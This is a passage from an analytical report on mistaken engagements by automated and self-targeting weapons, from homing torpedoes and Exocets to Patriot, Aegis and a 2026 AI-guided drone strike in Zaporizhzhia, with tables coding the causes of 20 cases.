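A more recent case was a plain failure of identification. On 26 February 2026 the US military used a short-range laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Funk and Toropin (2026), citing members of Congress, reported for the Associated Press that the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. The War Zone's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026) reports that US officials confirmed this, and identifies the weapon as AeroVironment's LOCUST laser. Congressional aides called the shootdown an accident, according to Arab News' *US military shoots down government drone in Texas accident, congressional aides say* (2026).

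*Pentagon Used Laser to Mistakenly Take Down CBP Drone* (Quesada, 2026) quotes an official statement describing a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication drawing on a New York Times report, says the shootdown happened because the border agency had not told the Pentagon it was flying there. A phone call would probably have prevented the mistake, as it might have at Grozny.

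Lasers of this type generally use software to keep the beam on a small moving object, so some of the tracking was probably automatic. No public evidence shows that a computer labelled the drone as hostile, recommended the shot or fired. As Watts warns, outsiders usually can't verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. The engagement was a confirmed mistake, but automation may or may not have contributed to it.

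Accounts conflict about an earlier firing in the same area. DroneXL reports that on 11 February the same laser system shot down metallic balloons near Fort Bliss, an army base. OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the border agency fired the laser on that occasion but did not hit a target. If the balloons were the target, that too was probably a case of mistaken identity.

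Like gunfire, a laser beam that misses its target keeps going. The Federal Aviation Administration closed airspace after both firings, and the first closure shut El Paso's airport for about eight hours. Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026) reports that, after a safety assessment, the agency and the Pentagon announced in April that the laser did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The assessment concerns aircraft that nobody is aiming at, so it does not show that crews have become better at telling whose drone they are looking at.

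The military has since used lasers on the border much more often. Corpi (2026) reports in *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* that an Army laser disabled three drones on 25 and 26 August. CBS News (2026) reports that by early September the total had reached 11 in less than two weeks.

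## What goes wrong when a weapon picks its target after launch?

A sailor beside a Phalanx gun can order it to hold fire, but the crew that launches a homing torpedo, an anti-ship missile or a self-targeting drone usually can't, because the weapon selects its target later and perhaps many kilometres away. Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict how it will behave where people use it and the ability to correct it when it goes wrong. Once a weapon without a radio link has been launched, its operators can no longer correct it, so their control depends entirely on how well they predicted its behaviour.

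### Torpedoes that circled back

In 1943 German submarines began to use the T5, a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. An Allied wartime handbook, U-boat Archive's *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, describes how Allied officers thought it worked. The torpedo ran straight for about 700 yards, then began to listen with underwater microphones, which could pick up an escort ship doing 15 knots from about 300 yards away. If the sound was loud enough, the torpedo turned and followed it.

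The straight run protected the submarine that had fired from its own torpedo, which could not distinguish German propellers from British ones. At 24 knots the torpedo took about 50 seconds to cover 700 yards, which gave the crew a little time to dive or go quiet. U-boat headquarters twice told commanders to dive deep after firing a T5, according to Wreck Diving Magazine's *The Fate of the U-869 Reexamined* (2009). The torpedo kept to a pre-set depth, probably about 15 feet for a shot at an escort, so it would pass well above a submarine that had dived in time.

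The submarine U-198 survived such an accident when it attacked a merchant ship in the Indian Ocean on 5 August 1944. *Just like a Training Exercise* (Llewellyn-Jones, 2007) reports, from the war log of U-boat headquarters, that the homing torpedo circled back, exploded close to the submarine and damaged it slightly. The torpedo may have homed on U-198, or its steering may have jammed. Torpedoes with no homing device also ran in circles, and one sank the American submarine Tang that October.

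Fatal cases are harder to establish because there are often no survivors. Divers who explored the wreck of U-869, off New Jersey, suspected that its own homing torpedo had sunk it, but official American histories later credited two escort ships. Homing torpedoes endangered the submarines that fired them, but no one knows how many of them were sunk this way.

### Missiles that home on radars

An anti-radiation missile compares the radar signals it receives with the frequencies and pulse patterns in its settings. Friendly radars often transmit on frequencies similar to those of enemy radars, and the missile does not send an IFF query to check whether a radar is friendly.

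In April 1972, American aircraft were attacking air defences around Haiphong, in North Vietnam, while the US warship Worden operated offshore. Two of the aircraft's Shrike anti-radiation missiles flew to the Worden and exploded just above it, killing one sailor and wounding several others. The pilots had apparently meant to hit radars on land. A Shrike could home in on any radar in the right frequency band, whether on a ship or on shore, so the pilots could avoid this mistake only by knowing where the ship was and not firing towards it.

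A similar missile, a HARM, hit an American B-52 bomber over Iraq in January 1991. According to the US Air Force, the missile homed in on the radar that aimed the bomber's tail gun. An Iraqi fighter pilot claimed to have hit the bomber, but the Air Force's version is more widely accepted. The bomber landed safely.

Accounts differ on whether the crew of the escorting F-4G mistook the tail radar for an Iraqi one before launch or the missile picked it up in flight. If the crew had already selected that signal, the missile homed on the target they chose, and the crew made the error. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot radar in 2003 made the same kind of error.

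### Atlantic Conveyor, 25 May 1982

An anti-ship missile such as the French-built Exocet carries a small radar. Near the end of its flight, it switches the radar on, searches a limited area and chooses one of the echoes there to home in on. During the Falklands War, two Exocets aimed at a British aircraft carrier group hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies, killing twelve people.

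According to Hansard (1983), a British defence minister told Parliament that ships in the group had fired chaff and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship". They instead homed on the Atlantic Conveyor, which was near the limit of their search area.

*Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, a website that draws on research by Gordon Brooks, gives a much more detailed reconstruction. Two Argentine jets approached at low level and climbed twice to search with their radars. The pilots saw one small echo with two large ones behind it, entered the position of the largest echo into the missiles, fired and turned for home. The small echo was probably the frigate Ambuscade, and the large ones were probably the carrier Hermes and the Atlantic Conveyor.

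The Exocets switched on their radars about five miles from where Hermes had been, with roughly half a minute left to fly. They may at first have followed chaff fired by Ambuscade and Hermes, and then seem to have searched again. By then Hermes had turned its bow towards them, which made its radar echo smaller, while the Atlantic Conveyor was turning almost side-on. Witnesses on Hermes saw the missiles head straight for the ship and veer away at the last moment.

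The Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff and should have pointed its stern at the missiles. They were coming from a bearing of 310 degrees, so the right course was 130. The ship was on course 170 and needed to turn 40 degrees to port. Instead, Hermes told it to turn to port onto course 040, which put it exactly side-on to the attack. The website suggests that somebody confused "port 40 degrees" with "port to 040", which is a good guess. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, agreed that the ship must have turned the wrong way and said the course made no sense. The papers of the official board of inquiry, which might settle the point, are open to readers but not online, according to the National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*.

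Whether this was a mistaken engagement depends on how strictly one reads the pilots' intentions. They wanted to hit a carrier and hit the Atlantic Conveyor instead, but it was carrying military helicopters and cluster bombs, and they would probably not have spared it if they had known what it was. I therefore count it only as a borderline case. It is more useful as evidence of how much the target depended on events after launch, including the wind that carried the chaff and the course another ship happened to be steering.

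A clearer mistake happened in May 2020, when an anti-ship missile hit the Iranian support ship Konarak during an Iranian exercise near the port of Jask, killing 19 sailors. Iranian state television reported that the Konarak had been putting out a practice target and was still too close to it. The missile's radar probably locked onto the ship's echo instead of the target's, but Iran published no technical inquiry that could confirm this.

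### How a camera selects a target

A picture contains much more information than a sound or an echo, and in principle it lets a weapon distinguish a tanker from a warship. Many drones now use software called a neural network for this. Its developers show it thousands of labelled pictures and adjust it until its answers match the labels. In flight, the network marks parts of each camera frame with a category and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". Other software discards the low scores, checks that the same object appears in successive frames and picks one under preset rules. The drone then steers to keep that object centred in the picture until impact.

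Most such drones have used this technology only after a person chose the target. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated it in March 2024. A pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the link. The software mainly has to follow an object. If no pilot chooses the target, the software also has to identify the object, so recognition mistakes matter much more.

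Neural networks work best on scenes that resemble their training images. Smoke, snow, dusk or an unusual angle can make them miss an object or mislabel it. Their confidence scores don't reliably reveal these errors, because a network can give a high score to something unlike anything in its training. Scharre uses the term "brittleness" for the way automated systems do well in expected conditions but can fail badly outside them. Drones running the same software can also all make the same mistake, so sending six doesn't provide six independent checks on a target.

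Look-alikes are a problem even in good light. A water tank can resemble a propane tank, and many armies drive the same lorries as civilians. An enemy can exploit this by putting out inflatable or wooden dummies, which fool a camera much as chaff fools a radar. Even a correct label may not be enough, because reliably recognising people doesn't establish that a particular person is a soldier, or that the soldier isn't surrendering.

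How much recognition errors matter depends on where the operators send the drone. A hypothetical network might recognise 90% of real targets and wrongly label one in 1,000 other objects as targets. In an area with one real target and 500 other vehicles, it would produce on average 0.9 correct target labels and 0.5 false ones, so more than a third of its target labels would be wrong. At a single site with one target and five other objects, fewer than one in 100 would be wrong. If the operators' information is out of date and the target has left, any target label would be wrong in either place.

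A drone can also recognise its target and still fail to reach it. The label shows where an object is in the picture, but a drone that simply steers towards it may fly into a wire, a tree or the corner of a building. To avoid these, the drone needs enough room to turn and an estimate of distance, which is hard to get from one small camera on a fast aircraft.

Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report, summarises a dispute about whether weapons that pick their own targets are more dangerous than others. Opponents argue that these weapons may fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. Some experts reply that weapons should be required to have AI, because an ordinary shell falls without any check on what it will hit. The reply is reasonable if the alternative is a shell, but a self-targeting drone often replaces a drone flown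 by a human pilot, who can see the target and call off the attack.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that Bubynets died in hospital and that the two men also died later of their wounds, which explains why RBC-Ukraine (2026) counted two dead and nine wounded on the day of the attack.

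The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian type that resembles a model aeroplane. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, reports that it was one of a group of about six. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing self-targeting versions on the city since May. Three days before the strike, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash warned that Russia was using them there on a large scale (DSnews, 2026).

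Ukrainian military officials and drone experts told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to this particular petrol station. Once close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station and never reached them, according to The Insider.

#### What the wreckage shows

The table lists the physical evidence separately from the conclusions it supports. Some of that evidence comes from other drones that hit the city, including some that failed to explode.

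| Evidence | Who has seen it | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No antenna for a control link | Ukrainian investigators, who showed reporters two other drones | Nobody was steering by radio |
| No radio signals from the group | Ukrainian officials and experts | Nobody was steering by radio |
| A camera and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer | Investigators; reporters photographed the computers in the two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model | The drone could process pictures on board |
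| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | The drone could navigate by landmarks |
| Code listing types of target, such as propane tanks | Ukrainian officials | The software could pick out an object by itself |

There is strong evidence that no pilot controlled the drone. A pilot can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna, but none of the published accounts mentions a cable.

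That does not prove the drone selected its own target, because a drone that follows landmarks to a fixed point also needs a camera, a computer and stored pictures, but no antenna. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. I think the code is better proof, because the module costs a few hundred dollars and can run many kinds of software. The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. But only Ukrainian officials have described the code, and nobody has published it.

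There is also some doubt about which drone the evidence came from. Kramer writes that investigators examined debris from the fatal attack and from others, and that officials could read the module from the fatal attack because it was not encrypted. The Insider mentions modules only in the wreckage of other drones, and Meduza notes that the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The drones were probably of the same design, so the doubt has little effect on the general claim that Russia was testing self-targeting weapons, but it makes it less certain what the drone in the fatal attack did in its last seconds.

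The claim about the propane tanks is an inference. The target list in the software shows what the drone could have attacked, but not what it had selected when it hit the wall. To establish that, investigators would need a log or stored camera frames from the approach, and neither appears in any of the accounts. The drone might have locked on to a tank behind the building, locked on to something else or still been navigating by landmarks.

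#### Was it a mistake?

People chose the petrol station as a target, so the drone did not stray to a civilian site that its operators had meant to spare. Local air defence officials told Kramer that in these trials Russia had been aiming at military recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. Other strikes fit this description. KP.UA (2026) reported on 6 July that Russia had attacked a petrol station in the city "again", and UNN (2026) reported that a drone hit another on 9 July, killing one person and wounding three.

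Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can expect people to be there. The strike therefore looks like a deliberate attack on a civilian place, which the definition of a mistaken engagement excludes. Only the point of impact was clearly unintended, and on that narrow basis the strike counts as an attack that missed its target and harmed others. Hitting the propane tanks could have killed more people, so the drone's failure may have reduced the number of victims.

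The known error in the Zaporizhzhia strike was in navigating past an obstacle. There is no evidence that the software mistook a civilian for a soldier or a civilian object for a military one. The strike is therefore important evidence that Russia used this kind of weapon where civilians were present, but weak evidence of how often such weapons misidentify targets.

Even the label "fully autonomous" is debatable under American definitions. The tanks at one named petrol station might count as a "specific target group" selected by people, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The drone would be autonomous if it could have attacked any object on its list that it saw on the way, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the software was searching before the drone was near the station.

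Bondar described the strike as the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also limits the claim to deaths caused by Russia. CNN Brasil's summary goes too far in calling it the first time AI-operated equipment had killed anyone, since two earlier reports concern possible attacks on soldiers.

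### Libya, 2020

In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo there, published a report with a short passage about the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. According to the report, as forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from Tripoli in 2020, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and soldiers. The report adds that the autonomous systems could attack without a data connection to an operator.

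The panel did not confirm any deaths from a Kargu-2, although many news reports took its sentence to mean that a robot had killed a person on its own for the first time. The sentence covers both ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons without distinguishing their attacks. It also describes the soldiers as "remotely engaged", which would fit an attack by a human operator at least as well as an autonomous one. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, later said that it does not attack unless an operator presses a button.

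The panel did not identify a date, place or victim for any attack in autonomous mode. It did not say what the drone's software had recognised, and it published no recording of such an attack. The passage is decent evidence that one side had a weapon with this capability, but it doesn't show that anyone used the capability, let alone that the weapon made a mistake.

### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

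The Ukrainian case has a named witness, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, but he makes drones and so has an interest in the story. In June 2026 he told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they found. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a later article in the same journal, places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

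Kokhanovskyy called the setting "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones had no video feed or other link to their operators, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, and Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial.

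The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and its rules forbid AI from making the final choice of target. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is building a system of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which is a reason for caution about his account. However, he also takes some risk by admitting to a test that may have broken his country's rules.

If his account is right, the drones did what their operators intended, which was to kill whoever was in the area, and the two reported victims were enemy soldiers. But with such instructions, sparing anyone else depended almost entirely on choosing an area where only enemy soldiers were present. The drones would apparently have attacked a lost Ukrainian soldier, a medic or a civilian who had refused to leave, even if the software had worked perfectly.

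The drones sent back no pictures, so their operators could not see what each one had recognised before it attacked. Small Wars Journal's later article warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes their attacks hard to investigate. There was better evidence in Zaporizhzhia, partly because the city had investigators on hand and the computers in some unexploded drones were readable.

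## How do the cases compare side by side?

The comparison covers 20 mistaken engagements, from a German submarine endangered by its own torpedo in 1944 to the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in 2026. The table also lists two other cases, Libya in 2020 and the test near Bakhmut in 2024, but the counts exclude them because nobody has shown that either weapon attacked anything its operators meant to spare.

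Each row covers one episode of firing by one crew, so the two missiles the Gettysburg fired at two jets count as one case. The case of the F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery is grouped with weapons that select their targets after launch, because the weapon was the aircraft's radar-homing missile and the Patriot never fired.

### The cause codes

Ten codes describe the causes. A case can have several, and a code counts whether it describes the trigger or a contributing cause.

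| Code | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Machine error | The computer misidentified an object, or the weapon's own sensor locked on to the wrong one |
| Crew misreading | People misread, misreported or misjudged information that was itself correct |
| IFF failure | A friendly aircraft did not answer, or the equipment failed to show an answer or linked it to the wrong aircraft |
| Air picture | Links, radars or notices that should have told the crew who was nearby were missing or wrong |
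| Poor display | The system held the right information, but the crew could easily overlook it |
| Training | An inquiry or an informed insider found that the crew had practised too little or learned the wrong habits |
| Pressure | The crew expected an attack and had little time to make sure |
| Mechanical fault | A part of the weapon broke or jammed |
| Firing arc | The weapon was free to fire towards friends or bystanders whose position its users knew or, in an exercise, could have found out |
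| Known software fault | Somebody in the service or at the manufacturer had noticed a deficiency in the software or its design before the incident, and it remained |

A case gets a code only if some positive evidence supports it. Somebody evidently made a mistake about Malaysia Airlines 17, but nobody has published what the launcher's crew saw, so that case has no code for misreading. If two explanations are still open, as with the torpedo that came back at U-198, the case gets a code for neither.

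The last code is the hardest to apply. The evidence is good for Patriot. Bode and Watts report that the Army knew before the 2003 war that the system's track classification was not fully reliable, and kept promising that a technical fix was near.

The evidence on the Vincennes is thinner and comes mainly from Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Jaffe was recalling events from almost 50 years earlier, and RCA's managers had some good reasons to refuse, including crowded screens and doubts that the rate could be calculated accurately from radar data. Still, the display could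 have shown that the report of Iran Air 655 descending was false, so the Vincennes gets the code.

Ding also cites a congressional audit that found Aegis's sea tests unrealistic because crews could predict roughly where, when and how the next simulated attack would come. The audit appeared three weeks after the disaster, but the auditors had finished their interviews months before the disaster, so hindsight is unlikely to have influenced the findings much. The audit is better evidence of weak testing than of a known fault in the display.

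Several codes, such as poor training and bad interfaces, match entries in a chart that UNIDIR drew up from a 2016 expert meeting on how autonomous weapons might fail. The chart also includes hacking and "flash war", a runaway interaction between systems. There is no evidence of either in the 20 cases, though an army whose weapon had been hacked might well not disclose it.

### The main table

"Homing" in the mode column means the weapon steered itself after launch. "Wrong object" means a gun locked on to something its crew had not chosen, or a missile or torpedo homed on such an object. The evidence column has three grades: a published inquiry, a partial official account, and press or disputed accounts.

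| Date and place | System | Mode | Last decision to fire | Kind of incident | What was hit; deaths | Trigger | Contributing causes | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ship missile systems** | | | | | | | | |
| 3 July 1988, Strait of Hormuz | Aegis, USS Vincennes | Manual | Captain | Civilian taken for military | Iran Air 655; 290 | Crew misreading: airliner taken for an F-14 | IFF failure, poor display, pressure, known software fault | Published inquiry |
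| 22 December 2024, Red Sea | Aegis, USS Gettysburg | Probably manual | Captain | Friend taken for enemy | US F/A-18; 0 | Crew misreading: "unknown" jets taken for missiles | IFF failure, air picture, training, pressure, known software fault | Published inquiry, redacted |
| **Land missile systems** | | | | | | | | |
| 4 October 2001, Black Sea | S-200, Ukraine | Manual | Unit in an exercise | Wrong object | Siberia Airlines 1812; 78 | Machine error: missile homed on the airliner | Firing arc | Disputed |
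| 22 March 2003 (GMT), Kuwait | Patriot, US | Manual | Crew | Friend taken for enemy | British Tornado; 2 | Machine error: jet labelled a missile | IFF failure, air picture, training, pressure, known software fault | Published inquiry (summary) |
| 2 April 2003, Karbala, Iraq | Patriot, US | Supervised | Disputed: command post or computer | Friend taken for enemy | US F/A-18; 1 | Machine error: jet or false track labelled a missile | Crew misreading, air picture, poor display, training, pressure, known software fault | Partial official |
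| 17 July 2014, eastern Ukraine | Buk, from a Russian brigade | Unknown | Unknown, presumably crew | Civilian taken for military | Malaysia Airlines 17; 298 | Unknown | Air picture, pressure | Published inquiry; launch decision unknown |
| 8 January 2020, Tehran | Tor-M1, Iran | Probably manual | Operator | Civilian taken for military | Ukraine International 752; 176 | Crew misreading: climbing airliner taken for a missile | Air picture, pressure | Published inquiry, incomplete |
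| 25 December 2024, Grozny | Pantsir, Russia | Unknown | Officers, according to a leak | Civilian taken for military | Azerbaijan Airlines 8243; 38 | Crew misreading: climbing airliner taken for a drone | Air picture, pressure | Partial official |
| **Automatic guns and lasers** | | | | | | | | |
| October 1989, Atlantic | Phalanx, USS El Paso | Unknown | Unknown | Missed and harmed others | USS Iwo Jima; 1 | Firing arc: gun followed falling wreckage | Unknown | Partial official |
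| 25 February 1991, off Kuwait | Phalanx, USS Jarrett | Supervised | The gun | Wrong object | USS Missouri; 0 | Machine error: gun locked on to chaff | Firing arc, pressure | Press |
| 4 June 1996, Pacific | Phalanx, Japanese destroyer Yūgiri | Unknown | Gunnery officer | Wrong object | US A-6; 0 | Crew misreading: order to fire came too early | Machine error, firing arc | Partial official |
| 12 October 2007, Lohatlha, South Africa | Oerlikon GDF-005 | Unknown | Apparently nobody | No valid command | Soldiers; 9 | Mechanical fault: sheared pin | Firing arc | Partial official |
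| 26 February 2026, Fort Hancock, Texas | LOCUST laser, US | Unknown | Unknown, presumably crew | Friend taken for enemy | US border agency drone; 0 | Air picture: no notice of the flight | Unknown | Partial official |
| **Weapons that select after launch** | | | | | | | | |
| 5 August 1944, Indian Ocean | Homing torpedo, U-198 | Homing | Submarine's crew | Wrong object, probably | U-198 itself; none reported | Unknown: torpedo circled back | Unknown | Partial official |
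| April 1972, off Haiphong | Shrike missiles, US | Homing | Pilots | Wrong object | USS Worden; 1 | Machine error: missiles homed on a friendly radar | Unknown | Press |
| 25 May 1982, off the Falklands | Exocet missiles, Argentina | Homing | Pilots | Wrong object (borderline) | Atlantic Conveyor; 12 | Machine error: missiles chose a different ship | Unknown | Partial official |
| January 1991, Iraq | HARM missile, US | Homing | F-4G crew | Wrong object, or friend taken for enemy | US B-52; 0 | Disputed: crew or missile chose the tail radar | Unknown | Disputed |
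| 24 March 2003, near Najaf, Iraq | Radar-homing missile, US F-16 | Homing | Pilot | Friend taken for enemy | Patriot radar; 0 | Crew misreading: friendly radar taken for an enemy's | Pressure | Partial official |
| May 2020, off Jask, Iran | Anti-ship missile, Iran | Homing | Unknown, presumably crew | Wrong object | Support ship Konarak; 19 | Machine error: missile probably chose the ship over its target | Firing arc | Partial official |
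| 6 July 2026, Zaporizhzhia | Molniya drone, Russia | Autonomous or semi-autonomous | Operators chose the site, the drone its aim point | Missed and harmed others | People near a petrol station; 3 | Drone failed to avoid a wall (no code fits) | Unknown | Partial official |
| **Not counted** | | | | | | | | |
| 2020, Libya | Kargu-2 drone | Unknown | Unknown | No mistake shown | Unknown | None | None | Disputed |
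| 2024, near Bakhmut | Ten quadcopters, Ukraine | Autonomous | The drones | No mistake shown | Reportedly two Russian soldiers | None | None | Press, from one witness |

Some cases could reasonably go in a different category. For example, if the Patriot battery near Karbala fired at a target that did not exist and its missile then hit the F/A-18, that case belongs under "wrong object".

Bode and Watts infer that the launcher near Tehran was in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer would not have confused the two. This is plausible, but it assumes that the computer's limits were fairly narrow, and Patriot's were not. They found conflicting expert opinions on the Buk's mode, so it remains unknown.

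This comparison omits one recent incident because nobody has published enough to classify it. On 2 March 2026, during the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six aircrew survived. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter. The case belongs with the land missile systems if a ground battery fired, but if a pilot identified the aircraft by eye, it was a human error, which this comparison excludes.

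### What kinds of incident go with which weapons?

These are numbers of cases. They can't show how often any weapon makes mistakes, because nobody has counted the uneventful uses.

| System type | Friend taken for enemy | Civilian taken for military | Wrong object | No valid command | Missed and harmed others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship missile systems | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
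| Land missile systems | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Automatic guns and lasers | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Weapons that select after launch | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

In seven of the eight missile-system cases, the crew or the computer misidentified an aircraft before launch. Siberia Airlines 1812 is the exception, because the missile homed on the airliner after launch. In that respect it is more like the Exocet strike on the Atlantic Conveyor than the other airliner cases.

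Weapons that select their targets after launch mostly attacked the wrong object, as expected from how the group is defined. The two exceptions were the F-16's missile, which hit the radar its pilot meant to hit, and the Zaporizhzhia drone, which apparently had a flight failure rather than a recognition failure. The five gun cases show no pattern and are spread over four kinds of mistake.

A person ordered the shot or launched the weapon in 16 of the 20 cases, as far as anyone knows. The other four are:

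- Jarrett, whose gun fired by itself at the chaff.
- Lohatlha, where apparently nobody gave an order.
- The F/A-18 near Karbala, if readying the launchers set off the launch.
- El Paso, whose gun may or may not have been in automatic mode.

In seven of the 16, though, the weapon then attacked something nobody had chosen, so human approval of the launch gave the victims little protection. Two of these seven cases, U-198 and the B-52, are uncertain.

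In the 20 cases, 928 people died, 880 of them on five airliners. Airliners account for most of the deaths mainly because they carry so many people. The errors that led to the Tornado's loss were at least as serious as those that led to the airliner's loss near Tehran, but the Tornado carried only two people, both of whom died.

### Which causes go with which weapons?

The last column shows how the totals change under a stricter coding of the Gettysburg case.

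| Cause | Ship missile systems | Land missile systems | Guns and lasers | Select after launch | Total | Total, Gettysburg coded strictly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Machine error | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Crew misreading | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Air picture | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Firing arc | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Known software fault | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
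| IFF failure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Training | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor display | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mechanical fault | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Missile crews fired under pressure in seven of their eight cases and with a missing or wrong air picture in six. The Vincennes crew was under pressure, but Aegis was tracking the airliner correctly when they shot it down. Siberia Airlines 1812 involved neither pressure nor a bad air picture.

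Unsafe firing arcs appear mostly in exercises. Five of the 20 incidents happened in exercises (Siberia Airlines 1812, El Paso, Yūgiri, Lohatlha and Konarak), and all five have this code. Jarrett is the only combat case with it. The definition is slightly broader for exercises, but only Siberia Airlines 1812 needs the broader version to qualify. The border agency's drone is the only gun or laser case without the code, because the weapon's crew hit what they aimed at.

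The code "machine error" covers two different kinds of failure. In the two Patriot cases, a computer gave people a false label and they acted on it. In the other six, a gun or missile locked on to the wrong object by itself. Neither Aegis case has this code, because the crew of the Vincennes supplied the label "F-14" and the Gettysburg's computer showed the jets as unknown. Grouping Aegis and Patriot together as similar automated systems would hide that people made the wrong identification in the Aegis cases and the computer made it in the Patriot cases.

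Four of the codes (IFF failure, poor display, training and known software fault) appear only in four American cases: the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the two Patriot shootdowns. Those cases have 24 of the 50 entries in the whole table, probably because investigators, insiders and reporters examined them more closely than the rest. I doubt that American crews have a special problem with displays or training. Malaysia Airlines 17 has only two codes because nobody has identified the crew or questioned them in public. None of the guns or homing weapons has a published inquiry, so a zero in those columns often means that nobody investigated that cause or that nobody disclosed the findings.

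The list also has no code for leaving airspace open, which would apply to all four airliners hit by land-based missiles. It has none for bad navigation either, so the most autonomous weapon among the 20 has no coded cause.

### Coding the Gettysburg case twice

The counts above give the Gettysburg six cause codes under a loose rule that accepts any cause press accounts draw from the Navy's investigation. TWZ and Air Force Times describe the faulty IFF and data link, the reduced radar coverage, the lack of joint training and the Houthi attack. The code for software is debatable, since crews had seen the IFF fail for weeks but may not have known why. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) adds that, by one account of the investigation report, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

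The code for crew misreading is based on a phrase quoted by The Washington Times (2025), that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft were friendly. If that is right, the crew had enough correct information to doubt that the aircraft were missiles.

Under a strict rule, a cause counts only if the Navy names it in its public summary. U.S. Fleet Forces Command gives three causes, but only the lack of joint training matches one of the ten codes, so the case has one code instead of six.

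Someone who applied the codes even more loosely could reach eight by counting the old IFF replies on the screens as a poor display and the label "unknown" as a machine error. Some findings would still not fit any code. For example, Task & Purpose reports that the investigation found the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet, but there is no code for superiors who fail to step in.

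The effect on the totals is modest for the common causes and large for the rare ones. Pressure falls from nine cases to eight, the same as machine error, while IFF failure falls from three to two. Only two cases involve ship missile systems, so one coder's choice can halve a count in that group. For example, both Aegis crews count as having had IFF trouble only under the loose rule.

The strict rule's results depend largely on how much an institution chose to put in its summary. The rule would remove only two of the Tornado's six codes, because the British board's list of eight factors covers machine error, IFF, the air picture and training. The Navy's summary, by contrast, covers the causes of the Gettysburg incident in a single sentence. The loose rule is instead biased towards incidents that many reporters covered.

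### How earlier studies chose their cases

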